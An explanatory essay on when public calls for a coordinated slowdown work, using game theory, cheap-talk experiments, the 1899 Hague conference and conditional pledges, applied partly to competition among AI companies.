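# What public calls for coordinated slowdown achieve when unilateral compliance is unlikely

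## Why actors want a joint slowdown but will not slow down alone

In a coordinated slowdown, rivals reduce the pace of an activity at the same time, under a shared understanding or agreement. The rivals may be states building weapons, countries burning coal or companies developing AI. A public call openly urges such a slowdown, whether or not the speaker promises anything. Governments, companies and scientists often make these calls because they want a joint slowdown, while saying, or showing, that they will not slow down alone. Doing what the call asks without waiting for anyone else is called unilateral compliance.

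The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) described the same pattern in ice hockey in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He cited a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published soon after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick. Players still went without helmets because they were vain, thought a helmet would slow them down, or feared opponents' ridicule. One player told the magazine that going without was foolish, but he did it because the others did. He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, said that seeing Green had convinced him to wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said. Schelling added that Awrey did not wear one, as anyone who watched hockey on Boston television knew.

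Schelling's article mentions no ballot, only the one player's remark, but a column in the Taipei Times (2005) retells the story with hockey players almost always favoring a helmet rule when they vote by secret ballot. Not every player agreed with the one Schelling quoted. Gray, in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, describes players' resistance when the rule finally came. Many players who went without helmets would plausibly have voted for a rule, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

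In 1979, the National Hockey League (NHL) required helmets for every player who entered the league after June 1 of that year. Anyone who had signed a first professional contract before then could opt out by signing a waiver. According to The Hockey News, about 30 percent of players had gone without a helmet in the season just finished. The rule did not force any of them to start wearing one, so the league would have full compliance only after the players who opted out retired.

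A rule of this kind lets people take precautions without looking timid, which private resolve cannot do. Schelling noted that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet the league requires. When everyone has to wear a helmet, others cannot infer anything about a player from it.

### Who hears a public call

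The player who spoke to *Newsweek* was making a small public call to opponents, the league, the fans and his own teammates. Larger calls reach much the same audiences of rivals, governments, the public and the speaker's own staff. A rival can slow down or offer to, and a government can make a rule. Members of the public can press rivals or governments to act, and employees can press their employer or leave.

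In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories' reason was that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and rivals answered in public. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours.

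A single call can also combine steps the speaker will take alone with steps the speaker will take only if others do too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, but left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits who had joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. By his account, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, so it should be discounted somewhat, but people with no say over a rival's pace can still make its present course harder to maintain.

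### Two games for five firms

How any of these listeners should respond depends on why the speaker will not go first, and game theory offers two main explanations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, though all prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In an assurance game, each player wants to cooperate if and only if enough others do. This game is also called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

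The same example can produce either game. Suppose five firms each choose to slow down or race. A firm that slows gets 2 for every firm that slows, including itself, and loses 1.5 for every rival that races. A firm that races gets 2 + *t* for every rival that slows, where *t* is the gain from overtaking that rival. If *m* of the other four firms slow, a firm gets 2(*m* + 1) − 1.5(4 − *m*) = 3.5*m* − 4 by slowing and (2 + *t*)*m* by racing.

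| Rivals that slow | Slowing pays | Racing pays if *t* = 0 | Racing pays if *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 12 |

Each firm gets 10 if all five slow down and 0 if none does. A firm that slows down alone gets −4. These payoffs are the same for any value of *t*, so the firms always want a joint slowdown, but none will start one alone.

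The lower rows of the table show where the two cases differ. With *t* = 0, slowing is the better choice once three of the other four firms slow (6.5 against 6), and its advantage grows when all four do (10 against 8). This is an assurance game, and both universal slowing and universal racing are equilibria, meaning that no firm would gain by changing only its own choice. With *t* = 1, racing is better in every row. Even when the other four firms slow, the fifth gets 12 by racing and 10 by slowing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The change from one game to the other comes at *t* = 0.5, where the fifth firm does equally well by racing or slowing if the other four slow.

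A public call can change what each firm expects the others to do. Suppose each firm thinks the other four will either all slow, with probability *p*, or all race. Slowing then pays 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average. With *t* = 0, racing pays 8*p*, so slowing is better once *p* is above two thirds. A firm that puts *p* at one half will race even though it would prefer a joint slowdown, and every other firm may be in the same position. A statement that raised every firm's estimate to three quarters would lead all five to slow, without a penalty or a contract. With *t* = 1, racing pays 12*p*, which is better than slowing at any probability. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 only reduces the advantage of racing from 4 to 2. A fine on racing would help because it changes the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 would sustain a joint slowdown once it existed, and a fine of more than 4 would make each firm slow whatever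 the others did.

A public call for a slowdown can be most of the remedy in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it can help only by leading to something else, such as an enforceable rule. Schelling made nearly the same distinction. Some improved outcomes sustain themselves once people confidently expect them, and communication may be enough to bring those about. Others require coercion, an enforceable contract, or a way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. Schelling warned that even in the easier case, people can stay stuck, each waiting for the others to switch.

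A partial slowdown also turns out differently in the two games. Schelling asked how small a group could be and still gain by cooperating while everyone else carried on. Among the five firms, the smallest such group is three, whose members get 3 each by slowing, compared with 0 when all five race, whatever the value of *t*. With *t* = 0, the two outsiders will want to join if the three are firmly committed (6.5 for slowing against 6 for racing). Without that commitment, each of the three sees only two others slowing and would rather go back to racing (4 against 3). With *t* = 1, the outsiders stay out and get 9 each at the others' expense.

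### Telling the games apart

In both games, all five firms race and truthfully say they would prefer a joint slowdown. The games differ only in *t*, which affects a firm's payoff only when at least one rival has slowed, so an observer cannot tell the games apart while all five firms race.

Small changes in the setting can also turn one game into the other. Schelling showed that the two may differ only in the number of players. In his diagram, a prisoner's dilemma is an assurance game with too few players for cooperation to become the better choice. In the five-firm example, adding players has the opposite effect. If *t* is 0.4 and all the others slow, a firm gets 10 by slowing and 9.6 by racing. If two more firms with the same payoffs enter the market, the figures become 14 and 14.4, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though no firm's motives have changed.

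One way to tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game is to establish the joint outcome by rule and then lift the rule. People go back to defecting if it is a prisoner's dilemma and keep cooperating if it is an assurance game. The NHL came close to running this test by accident when it let any player who signed a waiver play without a helmet in the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons. *Greg Smyth Was One of Hockey's Last Helmetless Players* (Barry 2018) reports that the league hoped television viewers would recognize the stars. Five veterans from before 1979 were already playing without helmets. Of all the other players, only Greg Smyth of the Calgary Flames took up the offer in regular-season games, for ten games by his own recollection and fewer by some other counts. Smyth told Barry that he had grown up watching the Toronto Maple Leafs play without helmets and wanted to try it, and that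 he had no particular reason for going back to wearing one.

By 1992, then, helmet use no longer depended on the rule, which fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. This is weaker evidence about 1969, because men who had worn a helmet for their whole careers may simply have come to prefer one, whatever other players did. Also, about 70 percent of players already wore helmets before the rule, and neither game predicts such a mixture if all players are alike. They probably differed, and Schelling's article allows for partial compliance to be stable when people differ in how much they gain from others' cooperation.

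Analysts of AI competition have no case of a lifted rule to learn from, and they disagree about which game describes the competition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), then rejects it. The paper argues that racing is against the racer's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. In the framework of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), universal acceleration is the only equilibrium under the stronger assumptions, but there may be others under the weaker ones.

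Whether players want a joint slowdown can depend on whether they consider a single round or the whole race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns a player more in every round whatever the opponent does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each per round while two safe players earn 1 each. Considering only a single round, neither player wants a joint slowdown, which game theorists call Deadlock. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping the loss. Once the risk passes 9 in 68, or about 13 percent, both players would do better if both were always safe.

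*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how firms' incentives to slow down change as the risk of disaster rises. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. When the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together (keeping level with the threshold), so a call for restraint cannot appeal to a shared interest in slowing down. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in an assurance game. When the risk is high enough, permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because the leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

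In the middle range, going first is unattractive and a shared expectation is valuable. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold. If the leader paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, against 0.3448 from racing at once. The loss is under 2 percent, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would instead start pacing once it caught up, the same first step would lead to lasting safety and earn the leader more than racing.

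### When the game repeats

Rivals usually meet more than once, and repetition can sustain a joint slowdown even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the five firms play the *t* = 1 game every year, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's. Each slows as long as everyone has slowed so far, and races forever once anyone has raced. A firm that races first gets 12 for one year and nothing after that. A firm that keeps slowing gets 10 a year, for a total value of 10/(1 − *d*), which is more than 12 whenever *d* is above one sixth. The threat is believable because racing is each firm's best choice when the rest are racing. But it works only if the others can see the racing. If they take five years to notice, the firm that raced gets 12 in each of those years, and *d* has to be above about 0.7 for slowing to be the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for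 their two firms. When each can watch the other's progress, the threat of renewed racing sustains permanent pacing as long as both prefer joint pacing to joint racing and the risk of disaster is not so high that racing stops being a credible threat. When progress stays hidden until a product launch, a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out, and at intermediate levels of risk pacing fails if that delay is too long. A joint slowdown therefore depends heavily on verification, the means by which parties check that the others are doing what they promised.

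### What a call might do

A public call might tell rivals something about the speaker's intentions even when it is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice, binds no one and cannot be checked when it is made. The speaker might add a conditional pledge, a promise to slow down if specified others slow down or promise to. The call might also recruit signatories to an assurance contract, which becomes binding only if a set number of parties sign. Because everyone hears the call at once, it might create common knowledge, so that each firm knows the others want a slowdown, knows that they know this of each other, and so on. If the speaker also takes a first step that requires a large sacrifice, the call might work as a costly signal, an act that reveals the speaker's intentions because a speaker with other intentions would not make that sacrifice. Or the call might be a request for a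 rule that binds the speaker and everyone else too, like the one the bareheaded player in *Newsweek* wanted from the league.

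## When a costless statement carries information

A call for a slowdown can carry information even if it is only cheap talk and leaves the speaker free to go on racing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject the idea that listeners should ignore such statements. If listeners act on what they hear, their actions affect everyone, including the speaker, so a speaker who would suffer from a listener's mistake has a reason to tell the truth.

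Their example is a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that does not suit her, she tells the employer the truth and the employer believes her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

### Why messages grow vaguer

Most rivals fall between these two cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a costless message can convey when two parties' interests partly agree. In their model, a sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both.

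Suppose a firm knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the government considers every value equally likely. The government wants to set a speed limit as strict as the danger warrants. The firm wants it stricter by an amount *b*, perhaps because limits hurt its rivals more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual limit and the one it wants.

Let *b* be 0.1. If the government took exact figures at face value, a firm that knew the danger to be 0.3 would report 0.4. If the government subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the firm would add another 0.1. Exact figures therefore cannot be credible, but two rough messages can. Suppose the firm reports "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The government sets the limit at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A firm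 that knows the danger to be 0.25 would like a limit of 0.35. It could exaggerate only by reporting "high", but 0.65 is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so it truthfully reports "low".

With two messages, the dividing line falls at 0.5 − 2*b*. If *b* is only 0.05, three messages are possible, covering the ranges from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. If *b* is 0.25 or more, no dividing line works and the government learns nothing. Messages therefore get vaguer as interests diverge. They are also vaguest in the direction the sender would like to exaggerate, so in this example reports of great danger are the least precise. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but shows that the theorem is correct.

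Even when both sides want the same thing, there is another equilibrium in which talk achieves nothing. If the government ignores the firm's statements, the firm has no reason to make them reflect the danger, and if they don't reflect the danger, the government is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists in every game of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to lie. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

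### Two tests of a promise

A call for a slowdown often includes a statement about what the speaker will do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out when they expect listeners to believe it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and do not mind where, "I'm going to the Italian place" passes both tests. A friend who was going somewhere else would have no reason to say it.

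The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a promise to cooperate in a stag hunt is self-committing without being self-signaling. In Farrell and Rabin's version, a hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other also hunts rabbits, perhaps because the two then compete for them. So even a hunter who has decided to hunt rabbits wants the other to hunt stag. Aumann concluded that the promise shows only what the speaker wants the other hunter to do, which both already knew.

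The same objection applies to the five firms when *t*, the gain from overtaking a rival that slows, is 0. If a firm says "I will slow" and convinces the other four that everyone will slow, it does better by slowing too, so the statement is self-committing. But the statement is not self-signaling, because a firm that plans to race gains 2 from each rival it persuades to slow and so has a reason to say the same thing. When *t* = 1, the statement is neither, because a firm always does better by racing, and one that plans to race gains 3 from each rival it persuades to slow.

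Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. They pointed to collusion, where one of two competing companies might say "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." This offer usually fails the self-signaling test, because the speaker would profit from the other's cut even if it planned no cut of its own. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from having such conversations about prices, and Farrell and Rabin thought that experiments and common sense generally supported the law. A joint slowdown also requires joint restraint, so this is some reason to expect that talk could help with one.

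The number of firms that speak also matters, because a lone caller may change nobody's behavior even if everybody believes it. Suppose *t* is 0 and the rivals whose plans a firm doesn't know will either all slow or all race. Before anyone speaks, a firm does better by slowing if the chance that its four rivals will slow is above two thirds. If one firm convinces the others that it will slow, each of them has only three rivals left to guess about, and the threshold falls to five ninths. If two firms are convincing, it falls to one third. If three are, the last two should slow whatever they expect of each other.

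### What players do after talking

Economists have tested these ideas by letting pairs of people send messages before they play a game for money. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) used a game in which each player could take 800 points whatever the other did. If both chose the risky option instead, they got 1,000 each, but a player who chose it alone got nothing. The same people played 22 rounds. Crawford (1998) reports in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that in the last 11 rounds, pairs almost never reached the better outcome without messages, but did so 53 percent of the time when one player could announce a choice and 90 percent when both could. Crawford interprets the effect as reassurance, since each player wanted to take the risk but needed to hear that the other would too.

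More speakers can also make coordination harder. In another game Crawford reports on, both players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different way of doing it. Pairs coordinated 95 percent of the time when one player spoke, 55 percent when both spoke at once, and 41 percent when neither spoke. Rivals who all want a slowdown but disagree about who should give up more are partly in this position.

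Aumann's objection does not strictly apply to the game with the safe 800 points, because a player who intends to play safe has nothing to gain by lying. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore compared it with a game in which playing safe earned 900 points if the other player took the risk and 700 otherwise. Their 160 subjects in Manchester each played one of the two games for ten rounds, some with two-way messages and some without. Subjects promised to take the risk about equally often in both games. After promising, they took it 87 percent of the time in the original game but only 45 percent in the new one. This is good evidence for Aumann's objection, although messages still helped a little.

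Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got very different results from 252 people in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, on paper, and the safe choice again paid more if the other player took the risk. The pairs reached the better outcome 86 percent of the time with messages and 16 percent without. When Charness ran the Manchester payoffs with the same procedure, the figure with messages was 84 percent, so the payoffs cannot explain the difference. Charness suggested three explanations, and nobody has settled which is right: written messages may be more believable than messages on a screen, players may find one message easier to interpret than two, or the two groups of subjects may have expected different things of each other.

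Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether players felt bound by what they had written, and found that they did not. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept only about one promise in ten.

| Experiment | Who sent messages | Would a player who defects gain if the other believed the promise? | Better joint outcome without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
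| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | about 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | about 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, original game | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, new game | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, message before choice | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, choice before message | One player | Yes | 13% | 38% |
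| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One player | Yes | not tested | 2% |

The row where the choice came before the message shows a test of Farrell's suggestion that Aumann's argument is much stronger when speakers decide what to do before deciding what to say. Charness had senders privately commit to a choice before writing their message, and everyone knew the order. Two of the six groups of players cooperated almost throughout, two almost entirely stopped cooperating, and two were mixed. Many real callers are more like these senders. A government that has passed its military budget, or a company that has ordered its equipment, has largely made its choice before it speaks, and its rivals know that.

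### Why talk works better than the theory predicts

Results from Charness's prisoner's dilemma don't generalize well to other kinds of communication. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet 2010) combined 45 estimates of how much communication increases cooperation when each person would do better by defecting. The average effect was large, at about one standard deviation. It was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. *Institutions and cooperation*, a later meta-analysis of six decades of experiments, tested nine features of such games. The two that raised cooperation most were communication and the use of rewards and punishments.

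One explanation is that the players are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes behave as if they want to cooperate when the other person does. In the five-firm example with *t* = 1, the fifth firm gains 2 by racing when the other four slow. A person who would give up more than 2 to avoid the guilt of doing that is in an assurance game, even if the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance that the others will slow can work.

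Talking also helps people judge how cooperative others are. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 74 percent of the increase to players making this judgment correctly and acting on it. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that discussion works by invoking social norms rather than by creating a group identity, while Pavitt (2018), in *The path to cooperative action during group social dilemmas*, argues that group identity, norms and trust all play a part.

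All of these explanations depend on who is talking. In *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, Goeschl and Soldà (2024) matched pairs of online participants with a third player who was either more or less trustworthy. Only trustworthy third players could use a round of pledges to increase cooperation. A public call should likewise do more when it comes from a firm or government that has kept its word before.

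### What groups pledge and what they give

The 2015 Paris climate agreement relies on countries announcing what they will do and then reviewing each other's progress. Shortly before the Paris conference, Barrett (2015) pointed out that in theory such a review is cheap talk and should not affect behavior. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this on 195 German students in 39 groups of five.

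Each student had 20 chips, 15 worth €1 each and 5 worth €0.10 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the five group members €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Each chip beyond 50 was therefore worth €0.45 to each member, or €2.25 to the group, so giving a €1 chip benefited the group but cost the contributor more than it returned. Groups chose a target, members pledged individually, and then everyone contributed in two stages. The targets and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see them.

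On average, pledges fell short of targets and contributions fell short of pledges. The results differed greatly from group to group.

| Chips the group contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 |

The six groups that were certain to lose the €20 had pledged 74.5 chips on average, enough to give them nearly an even chance of avoiding the loss. They had pledged less than the most successful groups, so the pledges carried some information, but mostly when they were low. With one exception, students who pledged little gave little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes hardly anything. This roughly fits Aumann's reasoning. A low pledge is believable because nobody gains by making the others expect too little, but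 everyone would like the others to believe a high pledge, whether or not they mean to keep it.

In three versions of the experiment, the students also graded each other on the scale used in German schools, but the grades did not affect their earnings. The grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. When students knew the grading would come at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher than without grading, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The average chance of the loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. Early free riding did much more damage than a lack of review. When one or two members gave little in the first stage, others who had been willing to cooperate cut back in the second.

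### From students to states and firms

Several things that make talk effective in laboratory experiments are weaker between states or companies. A student who breaks a promise may feel guilt that outweighs the few euros gained. A minister or chief executive has far more money at stake, answers to people who expect them to win, and may lose the job to someone who made no promise. Rivals can meet a chief executive in person, but they are judging an organization, and its next leader may be quite different. Most public calls are also written, or spoken to an audience that cannot answer.

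The evidence on group size is mixed. Balliet found that communication helps more in larger groups, while *Institutions and cooperation* found inconsistent support for any effect of group size on cooperation. Charness cites an experiment without communication in which small fixed groups settled on the best equilibrium and large groups did not. Barrett and Dannenberg expect free riding to get worse as groups grow. They add that the students in their experiment saw exactly what the others contributed, whereas countries state climate pledges in such different terms that the pledges are hard to compare.

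Laboratory players are usually anonymous and meet once, but states and firms deal with each other for decades and have reputations to protect. Charness thought this could make talk more effective outside the laboratory than in it. This effect depends on rivals being able to find out who broke their word.

### The Tsar's call of 1898

On August 24, 1898, the Russian foreign minister, Mikhail Muravyov, handed foreign diplomats in St. Petersburg a note on behalf of Tsar Nicholas II. It invited their governments to a conference on preserving peace and ending the growth of armaments. The Tsar promised only to take part, and did not offer to stop Russia's own buildup first.

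Money was a large part of the reason. Austria-Hungary was preparing to buy quick-firing field guns, and Russia, already paying for new rifles, could not easily afford to match them. The war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested that the two countries agree to go without the new guns for ten years. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, who liked to take credit for things, recalled in his memoirs that he objected and argued for a general limit on armaments instead. The worry he described, that Kuropatkin's offer would merely advertise Russia's financial weakness, was reasonable.

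Other governments accepted the invitation politely but distrusted it. Russia had taken a lease on Port Arthur in China that March, and the Tsar had approved an extra 90 million rubles for warships. In July, Britain had enlarged its naval program in response. Russia had not consulted France, its ally, and many in France felt that a freeze would mean accepting the loss of Alsace and Lorraine to Germany. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, ridiculed the idea in private.

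The suspicion follows from Aumann's argument. Russia was short of money and would probably have been glad to observe a freeze for a while. But a Russia that planned to use the pause to catch up would have issued the same invitation, because it too would have gained from every gun that Austria-Hungary did not buy. Foreign governments could reasonably infer that Russia was finding the arms race expensive, but not that it would hold back if they did.

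Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague from May to July 1899. The Russians now proposed specific limits, with no increase in peacetime troops or army budgets for five years, excluding colonial forces, and none in naval budgets for three. The German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that taxes were not crushing the German people. He also argued that limiting troop numbers meant little without considering railways, fortresses and length of service. All but the Russian member of a committee of military experts agreed that a freeze on troop numbers would be very difficult to arrange.

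Instead of a freeze, the conference passed a resolution that limiting military spending was "extremely desirable". The vague invitation had drawn 26 governments and the vague resolution passed, but the precise proposals made in between failed. We would expect this from Crawford and Sobel's model when parties' interests only partly agree, though they modeled one informed sender rather than a conference.

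The delegates did reach real agreements on other subjects. They adopted a convention on the laws of land warfare and set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which states could choose to use. They also signed declarations against expanding bullets, shells designed to spread poison gas and, for five years, dropping explosives from balloons. The Tsar's call had brought them together, but these agreements required much less of states than a freeze would have. A second conference at The Hague in 1907 confirmed the resolution of 1899 and noted that military spending had since risen considerably in almost every country.

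## Conditional pledges: "I will if you will"

The Tsar invited other governments to stop arming without saying what Russia would do if they agreed. In a conditional pledge, the speaker promises to act if others do. Weaker statements can sound similar. "Every company should slow down" is only a wish, so the speaker can keep racing without breaking a promise. "We expect that we would slow down if our rivals did" is a prediction, so a speaker who races anyway was wrong but broke no promise. "We will slow down if our four rivals do" is a pledge, though not a binding contract, because no court or referee will enforce it. Readers of Anthropic's June 2026 conditional statement about slowing down have to work out which of these it is.

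Rivals also need the speaker to specify who must act, how much and by when, who judges compliance, and what ends the promise. A usable version might read: "We will start no larger training run in 2027 if these four companies promise the same by March 1. An auditor whom all five accept will judge. Our promise ends on December 31, or earlier if the auditor finds that another company has broken its own." Leaving out any of these details gives the speaker a way out. Without an outside judge, for instance, the speaker can always decide that the others have not done enough.

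### What the condition adds

In the five-firm example with *t* = 1, a firm still does better by racing if its four rivals promise to slow unconditionally. If the four instead promise to slow only if all five do, the fifth gets 0 by racing, because the others then race too, and 10 by slowing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says more generally that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome a prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Schelling wrote about commitment to a conditional choice in 1956, and Howard applied conditional commitments to the prisoner's dilemma in 1971.

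All this assumes that the speakers keep their promises, although each would still gain by secretly racing. A conditional promise is also easy to make, because a firm that will slow only if everyone does never risks the −4 for slowing alone. A firm that intends to race can promise a great deal on a condition it expects to fail, and still get credit for the promise. Rivals therefore learn most from a conditional pledge when its condition has a real chance of being met.

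### When everyone waits for everyone else

Suppose all five firms pledge to slow if at least three others slow. Every firm keeps its word if all five slow, but also if all five race, because then none of them has seen three others slow.

One fix is to make each pledge depend on other firms' pledges instead of their actions. Each firm might promise to slow from January 1 if at least three others sign the same promise by December 1. Signing is safe because the promise has no effect until four firms have signed. By then, all four have promised to slow on the same day, so no firm has to go first.

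If two firms each make their pledge conditional on the other's, the conditions can refer to each other forever. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes this regress in a framework that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010. Firms can avoid the regress by all signing the same text.

If firms insist on different conditions, somebody needs a rule for combining their pledges. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) analyzes a rule that carries out the largest set of mutually consistent pledges. "Binary" means that each player contributes everything or nothing. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) explains the rule and its first experimental test in detail.

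Each of five players picks, from 0 to 5, the number of others who must contribute before they will. A player who picks 0 contributes in any case, while one who picks 5 refuses, since there are only four others. A computer then finds the largest group in which every member's condition is met.

Suppose the players pick 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5. A group of five is impossible because the player who picked 5 refuses to contribute. A group of four would have to include the player who picked 4, who needs four others to contribute but would have only three. The three players who picked 2 satisfy each other's conditions, so they contribute and the other two do not. If all five pick 4, the conditions allow either everyone or no one to contribute, and the computer resolves this circularity by choosing everyone.

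Reischmann tested the mechanism at Heidelberg on 195 people in fixed groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, players either kept 10 points or put them into a project that paid every member 6 points per contributor. Each player earned 30 points if everyone contributed and 10 if nobody did. But a player who put in 10 points got only 6 back from that contribution, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma. Some groups made conditional offers, while others simply chose whether to contribute.

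| What players knew | Contribution rate with conditional offers, last ten rounds | With a simple choice, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits from the project | 93% | 60% |
| Each player has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and knows only their own case | 81% | 53% |

The second row includes only players who benefited. In both settings, the two methods did about equally well in early rounds, but contributions later fell in the groups without conditional offers.

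The conditional groups did better partly because outsiders could join without risk. When three players contribute, they earn 18 each and the two outsiders earn 28 each. An outsider who switches to 4 has to contribute only if everyone else does, in which case each player earns 30. If both outsiders switch, all five contribute. The process can also stop at four contributors, because a single outsider earns 34 and has no reason to join. In the groups where everyone benefited, four or five players contributed in each of the last four rounds.

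Real rivals are more like the groups in which players did not know each other's benefits, and those groups had weaker results. Their contributions dropped sharply at the end, in some groups because a player tried to free ride and ended the cooperation. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (2022), which tests a more general version of the mechanism, conditional offers did no better than ordinary voluntary giving when players lacked this information. The computer carried out every offer automatically, so nobody could break a promise. These experiments are good evidence that conditional offers help when someone enforces them, but they do not test a public pledge that the speaker is free to ignore.

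### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both players cooperate. If one player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect, leaving the player who switched worse off than under joint cooperation. Neither player therefore gains by switching, even though they play only once.

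Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, with any number of players, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. Among the five firms with *t* = 1, the others can hold a firm to 0 by racing. The possible equilibria therefore include all five slowing, three slowing for 3 each while two race for 9 each, and all five racing. The programs make agreements self-enforcing, but the firms still have to agree on which outcome to choose.

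The matching program also fails when two firms both want to cooperate but word their programs differently. It compares texts character by character, so both firms will race. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical in any case. Governments and companies can publish a pledge, but rivals cannot tell from it what the next cabinet or board will decide.

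### How many people want to reciprocate

Without a computer to enforce it, a conditional pledge works best among people who like to cooperate when others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how common such people were among 44 students in Zurich. The students played once, anonymously, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens. In a table, the students entered how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A purely selfish player would enter zero every time.

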